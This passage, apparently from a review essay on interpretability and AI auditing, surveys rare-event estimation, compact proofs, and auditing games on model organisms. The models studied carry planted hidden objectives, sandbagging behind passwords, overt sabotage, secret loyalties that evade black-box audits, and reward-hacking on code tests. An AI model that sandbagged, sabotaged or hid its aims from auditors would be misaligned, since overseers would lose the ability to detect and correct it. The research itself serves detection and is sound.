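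Importance sampling did better than the recombination method at all three model sizes. The recombination method still did better than plain sampling, which almost never produces events this rare.

This ranking has not held up well. Wu and Hilton's measure of error was infinite whenever a method returned zero, so they adjusted the estimates before measuring the error. They fitted that adjustment to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models again with a measure that doesn't need the adjustment. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because its search had found nothing.

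Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that searches among activations instead of inputs. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions of activations that get through each stage, so if one in ten got through each of nine stages, the estimate would be one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did better than the new method because recombination tends to overestimate. An evaluator worried about catastrophe may well prefer overestimates.

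Wu and Hilton give a theoretical reason why searching for examples can't always work. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, so a search would put the probability of that string at zero. But someone who knows the function's structure can treat its output as random and estimate the probability as 1 in 2^256 without finding an example.

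Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Parulekar and Liu describe research by Angell and colleagues (2026), who steered a model's activations to make an unsafe version and collected harmful replies from it. By reweighting those replies, they estimated how often the original model would give a harmful reply to the same prompt, using far fewer samples than plain sampling needs. All of these methods use evidence from inside the model, but none identifies a mechanism. So far, researchers have tested the methods that recombine or search activations only on very small models and single-token outputs.

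### Proofs from the weights

A proof that covers every possible input holds whether or not the model recognises a test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for a very simple task. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, one attention head and no neuron blocks. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

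There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so the simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. But it quickly becomes infeasible for longer sequences, because each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models do the task. The head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. In the sequence 62, 62, 62, 63, for example, the 63 receives about 53% of the attention. If the other three numbers are much smaller, the 63 receives nearly all the attention.

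Their next proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. A mixture of two distracting numbers can't do more damage than the worse of the two would do alone, so they only need to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last one in the sequence, and one other. The work is now proportional to 64 cubed rather than 64 to the fourth power. Gross and colleagues reduce the work further by assuming the worst about the order of the numbers. They count any sequence they can't certify as an error, so the guarantee falls below the true accuracy.

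Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. The full table of attention scores has an entry for every pair of numbers, but a single rising scale describes it almost completely. Gross and colleagues replaced the table with this scale, allowed for the largest possible error this could cause, and treated all numbers well below the largest number as one worst case.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Quantities left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
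|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers into a worst case | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

Across 102 versions of these proofs, the shorter ones generally left less of the model unexplained. Among proofs of the same length that relied on a single scale for attention, the guarantees were tighter for models that followed such a scale more closely. Because a bad explanation leads to a weak guarantee, researchers can grade explanations without relying on how plausible they sound.

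For this task, however, testing gives a tighter bound on the error rate. Testing ten thousand random sequences would typically reveal about 8 errors, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.15%. The proof in the middle row shows only that the rate is at most 4.7%. But the proof is certain, whereas the conclusion from testing has a 5% chance of being wrong and depends on the sample being random.

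Proofs also require exact definitions of the inputs and of failure. "All sequences of four numbers" and "the largest" are exact, but nobody has an exact definition of the requests that real users will send, or of dangerous help. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could supply the definition. For instance, buggy code could be defined as any code that GPT-4 classifies as containing a bug, but a guarantee about such code would be only as reliable as GPT-4's classifications.

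### Why small errors become large ones

The biggest obstacle Gross and colleagues found was the part of the network they couldn't explain. The model computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. The researchers could describe each matrix as a simple main part plus a small leftover, and in the real model the leftovers have little combined effect. But they couldn't prove this without knowing why, so they had to assume that the leftovers combine in the most damaging way possible. The resulting allowance for error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. When they simplified every matrix in this way, the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

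For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with independent plus or minus signs usually add up to about 10, but they add up to 100 if all the signs agree. A prover who can't rule that out has to allow for 100, which is ten times too much. If the same thing happens in each of five layers and the excess multiplies, the final allowance is 100,000 times the real error.

This makes it harder to turn existing circuits into guarantees. If a circuit leaves 20 to 40% of the variance in a behaviour unexplained, as circuits typically do, a proof has to treat the unexplained part as if it hurt the model's performance. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why the errors cancel. Their models had one layer, and they left more complex tasks and networks with neuron blocks to later work.

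### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might give up worst-case guarantees and ask what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has built its research programme around this idea. Its researchers treat two errors as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them, and then they revise the estimate.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what this could achieve. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. If each holds one time in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10^18. Random testing would need about 10^18 runs to find this, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 million. But the estimate relies on the conditions being independent.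 If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The Center's researchers generalise from such cases to a conjecture they call the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. Because an explanation could meet this condition by containing the answer, the principle also requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

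The algorithm also has to reason from the network's structure, not from examples. If a network output 1 on each of 100 inputs, the algorithm would need a reason to think the other inputs behave the same way before concluding that the network always outputs 1. These explanations need not be readable by people, and the researchers expect most of them not to be. Such an explanation could ground a claim about failure rates in the network's components without giving anyone the understanding that Elster or Coleman wanted.

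The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of neuron layers without attention, with random weights and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. They estimated the average output by calculating how each layer would change the statistics of the inputs, without running any inputs through the network. The basic statistics are the average of each neuron's activity and how strongly pairs of neurons vary together, and further ones measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of these statistics makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

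In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked the most detailed statistics. Wu and colleagues also proved, for a restricted class of neuron functions, that their method outperforms sampling at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough.

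The method did especially well on rare events. Random sampling with 5,695 runs is worse than guessing zero when the true probability is below 1 in 5,695. With about the same amount of computation, Wu and colleagues' estimates were off by less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and they kept beating the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. At least in this setting, an account of how activity passes through the network can therefore do much better than plain testing on rare events, where testing is weakest.

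But this setting is very different from a language model. The estimates rely on an independence that is plausible for random weights, but training replaces it with structure. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, which they suggest may be because its guarantees cover only random networks. They list trained networks as an open problem and expect that solving it will require a record of the training process, so that researchers can build the explanation while the network learns. By 2025 the Center had made partial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained.

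The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the 2026 result as an early step. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that the Center's researchers moved to these simpler networks after studying small transformers, so the newer results are stronger but concern less realistic systems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the long-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This requires, among other things, a mathematically exact way to score the model's outputs or their effects on the world. The Center's new executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. An evaluator who has to decide about a large language model in 2026 can't yet use these estimates.

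## Experiments on models with deliberately planted behaviour

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary language model can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something. To measure how often audits miss things, researchers train a known flaw into a model, then ask people or AI systems to find it without telling them what it is. They call this exercise an *auditing game*. They call the altered model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Because the researchers know what flaw they planted, they can score the audit. They can also test whether auditors do better when they can read the model's activations, change its weights or search its training data than when they can only exchange messages with it.

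### A hidden aim and four teams

Many developers train language models using a *reward model*, a second network that scores replies. These scores have systematic errors, which the language model can learn to exploit. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not users would want it, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim. These three had the weights and the training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model.

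The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so their success cannot be credited to internal evidence alone. Someone who searches the training data and finds odd documents about reward models can work out the aim without looking at the activations. Separating the two effects would have required one team with the data but not the weights, and another with the weights but not the data. There were also only four teams, so if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Finding a feature that responds to reward models shows that the model represents them, but it does not show how that representation affects its replies.

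Human teams are expensive, and they can't audit the same model again once they know what was planted in it. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used AI agents as auditors in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. One agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### Models that underperform on purpose

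A model that hides its abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*, could pass a test for dangerous capabilities and still be dangerous. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. One team prepared five models. Cedar and Oak underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that they had the ability. Baobab, Maple and Yew did not sandbag, although Baobab used too many double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages.

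The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three honest models, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. They were 75% confident that it was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, which it was, but 92% confident that it was also sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, where it was doing its best. The auditors may have exaggerated these figures, because the rules rewarded high confidence.

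The audit of Yew shows how easily expectations can mislead an auditor. Yew was a copy of a small, honest model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had the original for comparison, but they expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so they became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

The internal evidence was better than the verdict suggests. The probes gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tests, more consistently than for any other model, while nothing in Cedar's transcripts looked suspicious. But the probes also responded to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors mostly ignored them because they couldn't be sure the probes were detecting deception at all. A better account of what the probes were measuring might have changed the result, though Taylor and colleagues doubt that the auditors could have reached a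 high level of justified confidence.

In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. To test a model, they trained it on a single correct solution from a stronger model and checked whether its score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so they caught it, and they cleared Maple. But they ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train Oak on the hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that the training would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by 35 percentage points. The auditors lowered their suspicion of Oak but not of Yew or Baobab, so they finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

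| | Sandbagging models missed | Honest models accused |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With training as well | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Tossing a coin for each model would give two or three correct verdicts on average. These figures come from one team and five models, so they are only a rough guide to error rates. They also don't separate the contribution of the probes from that of the other methods used in the first phase.

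Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because training can also improve an honest model. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on difficult science questions. This ambiguity matters less when the aim is only to measure what a model can do, since the score after training is informative whether or not the model was sandbagging before. The method requires access to the weights, but it doesn't require reading the activations or knowing how the network suppressed its ability. Models that sandbag to serve their own goals might resist it better than models locked with a password.

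### Comparing tools on many models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Their auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and had at most one other tool in each experiment. After investigating, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

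With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, at 58.0%, had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, starting from many varied openings supplied by a helper model. Two other tools that used a helper did nearly as well. One had the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and the other, *prefilling*, supplied the first words of the model's reply and let it continue (51.6%). When the agent had to think of the openings itself, none of the three tools did better than chat, largely because the agent used them rarely or badly.

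The tools that used the model's internals did worse overall. Five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped most, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the models trained most robustly against confessing. Steering models towards honesty was harmful, with a success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

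One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific laws. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent used these features to choose what to ask about, then confirmed the behaviour from the model's answers. But raw text completion and prefilling with a helper each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

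At other times the agent failed to use a good clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The results therefore depend on the auditor as well as the tool, and a more capable agent might get more from the same features. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so this benchmark can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

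In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could extract a fact that a model used but denied knowing. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction (for example, to reply in Polish), and a third answered as though it knew the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for.

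When the researchers asked for the secret directly, the best methods were again to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", or to have the model continue the user's side of the conversation. These methods succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but neither they nor the internal methods worked well for the secret word. Internal methods also helped with the other two secrets, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and its activations may then contain nothing about the secret. On ordinary questions, which the model needed the secret to answer, internal evidence usually helped. The same readings from the unaltered model generally gave no benefit, so the evidence came from the planted knowledge.

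### When the model's own explanations are missing or false

A tool that examines a model's internals adds nothing if the auditor could have learned the same answer by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules, and varying the models' explanations of those rules. For example, a model might decide to break a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models explained their rule correctly. Others gave no explanation or cited unrelated facts, such as whether the user had authorisation. An auditing agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and then predicted the model's decisions on new cases.

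When the explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, *gradient attribution*, which uses the weights to calculate how strongly each input affects the answer, improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, the method that comes closest to looking for a mechanism, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that such tools mostly showed which facts the model had read. A model reads all ten facts about a case even if its decision depends on only three, so the auditor still has to find out which three matter.

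They also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let I be the mutual information between the tool's output and the model's answer, given the information the auditor already has from outside the model. This measures how much the tool would reduce the auditor's remaining uncertainty about the answer. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). If I is 0.02 in natural-log units, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points, and if I is zero it can add nothing. The limit applies to an ideal auditor. A real one might also benefit from a tool that only presents known information more clearly.

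### Open sabotage and narrow loyalty

Outputs alone can be enough to catch a model that makes no effort to hide its sabotage. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Anthropic researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to examine the results. Without using activations, he identified all five models correctly.

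The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Scores for individual conversations nearly always flagged sabotage by the other two, but the averages hid it because even the harmless versions misbehaved more than a released Claude model does. The auditor made up for this failure of the aggregate evaluation by looking more closely at the outputs behind it, and found the evidence in the conversations with the worst scores. Three successes are weak evidence that such audits rarely miss anything. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time, if its chances with each are independent.

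Planted behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is harder to detect from outputs. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a secret loyalty to a particular party. Five output-based techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition that activated it. Detection rose modestly once they also knew whom the model served. This is direct evidence that a clean audit of outputs can't establish that a behaviour is absent, but it doesn't show that internal tools would have succeeded.

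### The results together

| Study | Planted behaviour | Auditors' access | Most successful method | Result | Evidence used by that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pleasing reward models | Weights and training data, or messages only | Several methods together | 3 of 3 teams with full access, 0 of 1 without | Mixed: training data, outputs and internal signals |
| Taylor and colleagues | Hidden underperformance | Outputs and activations, then training as well | Training on one example | 1 of 5 models correct, then 2 of 5 | Outputs after a change to the weights |
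| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours | Chat plus one tool | Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0%, against 35.5% for chat | Outputs only |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Secret knowledge | Outputs or activations | Supplying the start of a reply or user message | Over 90% for two kinds of secret | Outputs only |
| Zhong and colleagues, true explanations | Decision rules | Ten decisions plus one tool | Asking for the explanation | As good as any internal tool, or better | Outputs only |
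| Zhong and colleagues, missing or false explanations | Decision rules | Ten decisions plus one tool | Gradient attribution | 3 to 5 points better | Internal signal |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage | Outputs | Reading the worst conversations | 5 of 5 models correct | Outputs only |
| *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* | Loyalty to one party | Outputs | None without knowing the party | 0% | None succeeded |

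None of the successful methods supplied a full mechanism, partly because only one of these comparisons, by Zhong and colleagues, included a tool for tracing circuits. The internal methods that helped found a clue or showed which inputs mattered, and the auditor used this to ask better questions or make better predictions.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The same behaviour can be easy or hard to read from a model's activations, depending on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, and used seven training methods for each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their tools was the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's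 activations. On average, it led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for models trained directly on the quirk, but only 16.3% for models that had learned it by imitating one of those models.

This may be because the unnatural style of the texts used to plant a quirk leaves traces in the activations. A model that learns from another model's ordinary answers won't pick up the same traces. When the researchers instead planted the quirk during a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, it was usually among the hardest to find. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, where they had trained some models without enough unrelated conversation. This made internal methods look unrealistically effective at finding the secret word.

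Szablewski and colleagues' best results also generally came from comparing the altered model with the original. An auditor of a released model usually has no otherwise identical version without the flaw to compare it with.

Output-based tools can also benefit from the behaviour having been planted. In AuditBench, raw text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Such a model may write more of those documents when it continues raw text. If a flaw arises in ordinary training, there may be no documents about it to reproduce. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the most robust training against confessing, no tool beat chat by more than about 2 points.

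Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting often damages a model's general abilities. Wang and colleagues tested the *logit lens*, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would favour if the network stopped there, on 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. It revealed more about the planted quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The study didn't vary the damage independently of other factors, so the damage may not explain the result. But some failures of internal tools might be due to poor test models, just as some successes are due to artificial traces.

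A more direct check is to try the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and tested its causes by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language had all helped in auditing games, but none improved the agent's predictions.

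The comparison isn't exact, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden behaviour. The researchers also excluded steering and patching, which would have let the agent run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. Still, the tools' failure is informative, because their outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour but rarely connected the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, the tool that describes activations stated the causal link explicitly in only 0.6% of cases.

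### Finding a flaw and explaining it

Most auditing games reward an auditor for naming the flaw, usually with no extra credit for working out which components produce it. The success of output-based methods therefore shows that auditors can often find a planted flaw without knowing its mechanism, but it can't show that knowing the mechanism is useless. Taylor and colleagues' auditors restored Cedar's performance without learning how the network had suppressed it, and couldn't have said whether further training by a customer would bring the suppression back.

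Researchers could change the rules of the game to test whether knowing the mechanism helps with such claims about interventions. After naming the flaw, auditors would predict which kinds of retraining would remove it and which would only hide it, and the researchers would then retrain the model and check. One group of auditors would have an account of the components, and the other would have only the outputs and the training data. If the first group predicted no better than the second, the case for requiring mechanisms would be much weaker, at least for the kinds of flaw and retraining in the game.

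## Experiments on whether accounts of components predict behaviour

To ground an evaluation, an account of a model's components should predict what the model will do on inputs that researchers didn't use to build the account, or after a change they haven't yet made. Researchers have looked for such predictions in ordinary models and in models that picked up broad misbehaviour as a side effect of narrow training.

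### Four claims about a component

Hu and colleagues distinguish four claims about components, each needing stronger evidence than the last: that a component contains some information, that the network uses this information, that the component has a particular role, and that the components' roles fit together in an organised whole. A claim can be false even when the weaker ones are true.

A quirk in the data can make a model seem to represent information that it doesn't. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that was fairly good at telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. But it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. The feature's accuracy was therefore not evidence that the model represented who had written a text.

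A network may also hold information that it doesn't use. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require. A claim about a component's role can fail even when the model needs that component. Quirke studied attention heads that a Qwen model needed for clock arithmetic, but he found no sign that they carried the instruction to add.

Hu and colleagues illustrate *organisation* with an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of one brain region stay active. When scientists briefly silenced one half, the activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not. Apparently either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who had silenced only one half could have described its role correctly but still mispredicted what would happen if both failed.

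Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to match their claims to their evidence, and they use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claims. The first level covers correlations, and the second covers the average effects of interventions such as ablation and patching. The third covers what the model would have done on a particular prompt if something had been different, which is much harder to verify. An evaluator who explains a single dangerous reply is often making a claim of the third kind.

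### Tracing computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace whole computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly released Anthropic model. They built a copy of it with 30 million features in place of its neurons. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features affected which others on the way to the answer. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the activity of the same features in the real model.

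One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it might have worked out Texas first, and the graph showed both routes. To test the route through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the features that had represented California in a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Texas features alone would have shown only that they mattered. The swap is better evidence of their role, because the researchers could predict which wrong answer the model should give. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, mainly when the replacement wasn't a US state.

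In another prompt, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia. The prompt never mentioned that condition, but features for it were active, along with weaker ones for gallbladder disease. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

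Researchers can test an account of a component more strongly by checking whether it holds in a setting very different from the one where they developed it. Using sums such as 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues identified a feature that helps a model add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was apparently adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model's output changed to 1998, as they had predicted from their account. They hadn't predicted that the feature would be active in the reference list, which they found by searching for texts that activated it.

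These examples were chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. For example, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph why the model asked about chest pain in a case of suspected heart failure. The copy predicts the effect of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grow over further layers.

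The low success rate matters most for claims that a model does not contain something. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains some dangerous computation. The evaluator searches for it with a method that would find it a quarter of the time if it were there and never gives false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%.

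### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. For 36 + 59, some features put the sum near 92 and others determine that it ends in 5, which together give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. An evaluator who relied on this explanation would have been wrong about the method, even though the answer was right.

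In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in several open models. They looked for the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic and worked out when each became active. Many followed a simple rule, such as responding when one of the numbers lay in a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted the rule. No neuron computed the answer alone, and the researchers found no single step-by-step procedure that the neurons carried out. The combined effect of many such rules explained most of the models' accuracy.

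This finding helps predict how a model will do on sums outside the test. A model that had learned the method taught in school should be able to add much longer numbers than those in the test, apart from occasional slips. If it relies instead on many partial rules, it may fail on sums the rules don't cover, so a high score on short sums is weaker evidence that it can do long ones. An evaluator could discover the same weakness by testing long sums, and the account of the neurons gives a reason to do so.

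### Several accounts of one network

Even when an account passes the usual tests, another account may be equally good. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions and searched them exhaustively for explanations. One function was "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is, and return true if either check succeeds. The two methods give the same answers for all four possible pairs of inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

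Méloux and colleagues used two common research strategies. In one, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. In the other, they start from a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network that match its steps. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several incompatible algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

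This is more serious than the finding that sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide a network into different features, because two sets of features might still describe the same computation. But how much it matters depends on the claim. Accounts that predict all the same answers may still make different predictions about what happens when someone removes a component, so a developer who plans to edit the network needs to know which one to trust. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the model. The networks in their study were tiny, and nobody could search a large model exhaustively for rival explanations.

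### A persona behind broad misbehaviour

Training a model to give one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o, each on thousands of incorrect answers about a single subject. The version trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

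To find out what had changed, the researchers ran 44 prompts that might bring out the misbehaviour through the model before and after training, and compared the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features they had selected for their increase in activity. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them less malicious. The increase in this feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned versions from the aligned ones across all the subjects they tried.

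Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the computer code was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the answers were incorrect and the misalignment score was still zero.

However, each mixture produced a separate model, so the signal appeared at a lower proportion of bad data, not at an earlier time. It showed what training on a higher proportion of the same data would do. It is less clear whether the signal also revealed something about the model trained on 5% bad data, because that model behaved well on all the test prompts. The model may have had a tendency to misbehave that was too rare for the tests to detect, or the feature may have been too weak to affect its behaviour.

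A model that had learned to cheat on programming problems gives better evidence. It also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before it learned to cheat. In other tests, this kind of training had made models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Despite the zero score, someone monitoring the feature would have had a reason to run those other tests.

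Wang and colleagues chose the toxic persona feature because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for. When they ranked features by their increase on the training data alone, without the prompts that bring out misbehaviour, this feature was still among the top 100, along with three features for sarcasm. But they would have had to interpret the 100 features one by one, or test their effects on behaviour, to learn which ones mattered. They call this a relatively easy case, because the misbehaviour was obvious and the training that caused it was brief.

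The researchers' evidence shows that the toxic persona feature affects behaviour and gives a plausible account of its role, but it doesn't show how the whole mechanism works. Steering with the feature led to more illegal recommendations without making the model's answers less accurate, but no single feature reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour in any of the trained models. The researchers suggest that explaining this may require studying circuits.

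Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later supported part of their account in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, where they found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

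This suggests that training a model on those documents would make it misbehave. Those documents did not reliably have this effect, but artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The features are therefore a good guide to what steering will do, but not to which texts will cause the problem. The form of the training data seems to matter as well as its content.

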